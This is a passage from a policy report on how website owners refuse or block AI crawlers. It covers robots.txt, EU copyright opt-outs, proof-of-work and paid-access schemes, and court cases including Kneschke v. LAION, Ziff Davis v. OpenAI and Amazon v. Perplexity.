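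The owner also needs the robots.txt file as it stood at the time to show that a fetch in the log broke a rule, so it helps to save a dated copy whenever the file changes. The owner can help rule out an impostor by comparing the visitor's IP address with the ranges the operator publishes, or by checking the request's signature if it has one. Hosting companies often delete logs after a few weeks, so it helps to copy the relevant lines early.

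These records can matter in court. According to heise's *AI Training*, German law requires the copyright owner to supply a machine-readable refusal and the user of the work to prove that it complied with it.

Proving that a company trained a model on the page is much harder. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The summary includes the names of their crawlers and largest sources, but only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped two million domains would list 200,000, which would probably not include a small cooking site. The Commission recommends that developers answer owners who ask about their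 own domains, but this is voluntary.

An owner should complain first to the crawler's operator, because the cause may be innocent, such as a copy of robots.txt that was a few hours old. Companies that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice have agreed to name a contact for such complaints. An owner can also write to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the owner would receive none of that money.

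### Blocking a crawler

A block adds the barrier that robots.txt lacks. The site's server, or a firewall service in front of it, checks each request and does not send the page if the visitor fails a test.

| What the filter checks | What it stops | Who else it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| The crawler's name | Crawlers that identify themselves honestly | Useful services that share the same crawler |
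| The network address | Traffic from known data centres or operators | People on a university network or VPN |
| Behaviour, such as speed and mouse movements | Some bots that look like browsers | People who navigate by keyboard or voice |
| A puzzle or calculation | Some bulk collection | People with old devices or visual impairments |
| A login | Visitors without an account | Casual readers, search engines and archives |

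CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* calls address blocking costly and often ineffective. Another approach is to require a small amount of computation for each visit. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted in 2025, has the visitor's browser search for a number that produces a code beginning with several zeros. If the code must begin with four zeros in hexadecimal, where each digit has 16 possible values, the search takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average.

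A computer that makes a million attempts a second finishes in 0.07 seconds, which a reader won't notice. A crawler that had to do this for each of a million pages would need 18 hours of computing, which would be a nuisance but would hardly deter an AI company. A fifth zero raises the crawler's computing time to 12 days, but it also makes the reader wait a second, or ten seconds on a phone a tenth as fast.

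Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on websites new to its service. Large publishers no longer need to maintain their own blocklists, but one company's classification of a bot now affects access to a large number of sites.

### What blocking costs

The most immediate drawback of blocking is lost search visibility. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to stay out of Google's AI summaries also disappears from its search results, because Google uses the same crawler for both. Google now offers an opt-out from its AI search features, and the Commission has asked publishers whether it is useful. Their answers were due on 28 August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*.

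An archive can't go back and save page versions it missed while a site was blocking it, so those gaps are permanent. In August 2025 Reddit began restricting the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine keeps copies of old web pages, after finding that AI companies had taken Reddit posts from the archive. The archive had done nothing wrong, but Reddit saw it as an unprotected route to its posts.

A firewall can also block researchers, because the crawler a team needs to track changes in official health advice looks much like one collecting training data. European law lets a site owner refuse commercial data mining but not mining by research organisations for scientific purposes. A firewall treats both the same unless someone sets up an exception for each research team.

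A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for disabled users. Suppose a site has 70,000 human visits a day, and its filter wrongly stops 700 of them, or 1%. If 1,400 of the visits come from people using assistive software and the filter stops 140 of those, the error rate is 10% for them and 0.8% for everyone else. The owner would see the difference only by testing the site with assistive software. Blocking agents can also prevent someone who has trouble using a mouse from having an agent fill in a form.

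### Charging for access

A site owner who can effectively block crawlers can also charge for access. In the system Cloudflare introduced in 2025, a crawler that requests a page receives code 402, "payment required", with a price. The crawler's operator can decline, or accept by repeating the request with a header that agrees to the price. If the operator accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the operator and passes the money to the site owner. An operator can also include a maximum price in its first request to avoid having to send a second.

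At half a cent a page, a crawler that took all 2,000 recipes on a cooking site would owe $10, and one that took a newspaper's million articles would owe $5,000. A training crawler may need each page only once, so prices like these won't replace lost advertising. Fees for pages fetched to answer users' questions could add up to more, since the same page may be fetched repeatedly. The largest publishers have preferred to negotiate licences.

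At half a cent per page, access to a billion pages would cost $5 million, which a leading AI company can easily afford but a university department cannot. If every site charged, owners would need to offer researchers free or cheap access to avoid leaving the web's text to the richest developers.

### The right to refuse in Europe

European law gives some opt-outs legal force. Copyright law normally requires permission to copy a protected page, and training involves copying. The 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions to this rule for text and data mining.

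| Rule | Who it applies to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 of the directive | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Permits mining for scientific research, with no opt-out |
| Article 4 of the directive | Anyone with lawful access | Permits mining unless the rights holder has reserved the right |
| Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act | Developers who put general-purpose models on the EU market | Requires a policy for finding and complying with reservations |
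| 2025 code of practice | Companies that sign its copyright chapter | Commits them to use crawlers that follow robots.txt |

Under Article 4(3), the rights holder must make the reservation expressly and, for online content, "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A valid reservation removes the exception, so the developer needs permission. If the developer copies the page without it, the rights holder can sue for copyright infringement. The preference statement or file has legal force only because it reserves an existing right.

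The AI Act adds a public regulator to this private right. The Act's duty applies to every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it signed the code. The code is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories must also follow later versions of robots.txt if the IETF shows that AI developers and content owners can feasibly use them, so the IETF's preference statements could become part of European practice.

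### The unfinished list of opt-outs

Signatories also promised to respect other machine-readable formats from standards bodies or an EU-led process. The Commission therefore set out to produce a list of generally agreed formats. It consulted from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

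The consultation evaluated seven formats and revealed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by CEPIC, a European association of picture agencies. In *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, the German technology association Bitkom considered none of the seven mature or widely adopted enough to become a standard. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not settle the matter, and the Commission postponed the second one.

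The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which presents the technology industry's view, objects especially to TDMRep and to the Creator Assertions Working Group's marks inside media files. It argues that TDMRep repeats what robots.txt already does and can contradict it, for example when a site reserves its rights in one file and allows GPTBot in the other. Marks inside files are easy to alter, and platforms routinely strip them. The paper also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshop.

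The complaint that signals can contradict each other is a good reason to adopt a rule for resolving contradictions, as the IETF draft does. The complaint that marks can be stripped is also fair, but robots.txt doesn't help a photographer whose picture appears on other people's sites.

The Commission paid for a study of a registry as a way round this. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* describes the proposal. Software would compute a fingerprint from the content of each work, so that a developer could recognise a renamed or reformatted copy and look up the owner's refusal. The registry would not determine who owns a work, so a false entry could still cause trouble. The British government considered a similar registry as part of a planned opt-out system, but shelved the plan after creators objected to the burden of opting out.

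On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the problems with Article 4. For now, robots.txt is the only format the code names, and an owner who uses another one risks a court rejecting it.

### A refusal in ordinary English

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, built a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-caption pairs for training AI. It downloaded a photograph by the German photographer Robert Kneschke from a picture agency whose website prohibited automated downloading and scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The prohibition was written in ordinary language for people to read.

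*Landmark Court Decision in the EU* explains that in 2024 the regional court in Hamburg leaned towards accepting an opt-out written in ordinary language as machine-readable, because modern AI can work out what it means. The court did not have to decide the question, because it found that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research.

On 10 December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION but took the opposite view of the refusal, holding that an ordinary sentence was not machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The general exception therefore covered LAION as well. The agency had also not mentioned data mining, so software would have had to interpret the prohibition to see that it covered mining.

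Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025, since language models can now extract meaning from opt-outs written in ordinary language. A developer whose model can summarise contracts could hardly argue that it cannot recognise "no scraping". Acting on such opt-outs reliably across billions of pages is harder, because a crawler would first have to find the right page of terms, then decide which works it covers and whether an exception applies. An owner can avoid this dispute by adding two lines to robots.txt.

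Kneschke's case was pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in May 2026. Even if the court accepts the form of his opt-out, he may lose, because nobody can opt out of the research exception.

### Chatbots at the EU's highest court

The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice of the European Union may not clarify Article 4. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training and the chatbot's answers infringe a publisher's rights.

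In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. In case they disagree, he also gave a provisional analysis, in which he found no conflict between the mining exception and copyright law's general limits on exceptions. His advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. In July, the Commission expected this case to settle how Article 4 works.

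Advocate General Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. European law gives publishers a separate right over the online use of their articles by internet services. *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) reports that he thinks a chatbot can infringe this right if an article's wording or form remains systematically recognisable in its answers, to the point where users no longer need the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. If the Court agrees, a publisher would have a claim against a company whose chatbot paraphrases too closely, even if the company fetched the page only to answer a question and never trained on it.

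A stronger right would help publishers only if they could risk using it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 market assumptions in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, and he says no competition authority has found that they can. A newspaper that depends on Google for its readers may have a valid right to refuse but not dare to use it.

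### Crawlers in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4(3), so an owner has to sue under an older law. Ziff Davis sued under the ban on circumventing access controls, but Judge Stein rejected the claim because robots.txt does not control access. He also held that even if the file did control access, ignoring an instruction would not be circumvention, which requires something closer to breaking a lock or decrypting a file.

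Ziff Davis pointed to a 2007 case, *Healthcare Advocates*, in which a court had accepted robots.txt as an access control. The file counted as one there because the Wayback Machine's software enforced it, stopping people from viewing the site's archived pages. An owner who blocks a crawler and catches it getting past the block is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who only published a refusal.

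Stein also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on the articles, because federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect essentially the same rights. Publishers might otherwise sue in state court over any use they had refused.

The lawsuit continues without those claims. OpenAI had not asked the judge to dismiss the main claim, that it infringed copyright by training on the articles, and he let several other claims proceed. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that a new Supreme Court decision ruled out the claim that it contributed to infringement by others, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The outcome may depend largely on whether training is fair use, and it isn't settled what role, if any, an owner's robots.txt plays in that question.

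A site could also rely on contract law, but it has to show that the crawler's operator agreed to its terms. That is easier if the operator clicked "I accept" to open an account than if the terms sat behind a link at the bottom of a public page. Hacking law is less promising for public pages. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that LinkedIn probably could not use hacking law to stop the company hiQ from collecting profiles that anyone could see.

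### Amazon's case against Perplexity's agent

Pages behind a login seemed to be different. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against accessing a computer without authorisation, and under a similar Californian law.

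A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but it never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. The main issue was who was accessing Amazon. The court held that Perplexity's assistant is a tool that customers use on their own computers, so Perplexity itself probably did not "access" Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges also worried that adopting Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

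On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the lower court, which has not yet decided it.

The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other theories, such as tort. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon could presumably close the account of a customer who shops through an agent, though few shops would want to do that to paying customers.

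An agent that runs on its developer's servers might be treated differently, because the developer's own computers contact the site. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman suggests that courts will now have to examine what a software provider does for its users, and that past an "undefined and currently invisible line" the provider becomes responsible. Developers and site owners will have trouble planning without knowing where that line is.

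### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Browser privacy signals have already provided a test of how legal force affects a signal. Do Not Track was a header, "DNT: 1", that a browser sent to ask websites not to track its user. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the major browsers soon added it. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many web standards, spent years trying to agree on how websites should respond, but advertisers, privacy advocates and browser makers could not agree even on what counted as tracking.

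In 2012 Microsoft announced that it would turn on the Do Not Track signal by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers declined to honour it, arguing that it no longer expressed a user's choice. California passed a law in 2013 that required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and many stated that they did not respond to it. The W3C working group on the signal closed in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

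Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched in 2020, is technically almost the same. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1". But California's privacy law, in force since that year, already gave residents a right to stop businesses from selling their personal data. State regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid use of that right. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states have similar rules. California's regulators have penalised companies for failures with the signal and with other opt-outs:

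| Company | Date | Penalty | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | It did not treat the signal as a request to stop selling data |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | It kept sharing readers' data with advertisers after they opted out |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | It did not honour opt-out signals |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | It applied some opt-outs to one device or service, not to the user's whole account |

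These are small sums for large companies. Tractor Supply's penalty was less than 0.01% of its annual sales of about $15 billion. But the law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and three times as much for intentional ones. A company that ignored the signals of 10,000 Californians could in theory owe $25 million. Settlements also require companies to fix their systems, and lawyers at other companies can see that the law is being enforced.

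From 1 January 2027, another California law will require browsers to include an easily found setting that sends an opt-out signal. Until now, Chrome users, for example, have needed an extension to send one. The law does not require browsers to turn the setting on by default, so businesses will find it harder to repeat their objection to Internet Explorer 10, that a default signal does not reflect the user's choice.

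Both signals are a single line in a request, so the technology does not explain why one failed and the other has had some success. In California, the legal right came before the second signal, so businesses did not have to agree among themselves on whether to respect it. The right is also narrower than "do not track", which made it possible to define. A regulator can test compliance from outside by visiting a site with the signal on and watching whether the browser still sends data to advertisers.

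AI opt-outs have only some of these advantages. EU law gives a right to opt out, but there is no full list of accepted signals. In the United States, opt-out signals are widely used without a general legal right behind them. In either place, a regulator would need to inspect a company's records to check whether it had trained on pages that had opted out.

### Should a refusal bind?

Publishers argue that a voluntary signal gives an advantage to the companies that ignore it. If one developer leaves out every site that refuses and a competitor does not, the competitor gets more text without paying for it. The first developer then has a reason to stop complying, and the publisher has to do the work of blocking both. In March 2026 the European Parliament sided with publishers in a non-binding resolution that called existing EU rules insufficient and asked for fair payment. Even Creative Commons,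 which exists to encourage sharing, says that AI companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt.

Those who warn against binding signals have different worries. Creative Commons wants research and public-interest uses protected, and asks for a broader research exception. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that each restriction on data mining reduces AI's economic benefits, and that copyright can still protect creators when a model's output copies their work. Biga still supports the European opt-out as a compromise, provided that refusals are standardised and machine-readable. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, in a brief supporting Perplexity against Amazon (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). Goldman fears that if every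 website's stated wishes were binding, people could break the law by visiting a site without reading its conditions.

Goldman's fear applies to a rule that enforces whatever a site owner writes, but much less to one like California's, which ties a defined signal to a defined right and covers nothing else. The burden on small developers also depends partly on how the rule is designed. Supporting seven formats with conflicting rules could take a small team months, while a large company could easily afford it. Supporting one or two formats, with a free, shared program for reading them, would cost both very little.

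Binding opt-out signals do endanger research, but they may be less of a threat to it than blocking is. Lawmakers can write exceptions into a rule, as they did in Article 3, which lets a university mine a site that has refused AI training. An owner who does not trust the signal will put up a firewall instead, which will stop the university along with everyone else. Weak signals therefore won't keep the web open for long once owners can block access.

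Choosing the default setting is harder. If a refusal were binding and a few hosting companies switched it on for all their customers, they could withdraw millions of pages from AI training without most of the owners having made a choice. If it is off by default, pages stay available for training even when their owners don't know they can refuse, as with the artists who had never heard of robots.txt. A hosting company could clearly ask customers for their preference when they set up a site, and publish none until they answer.
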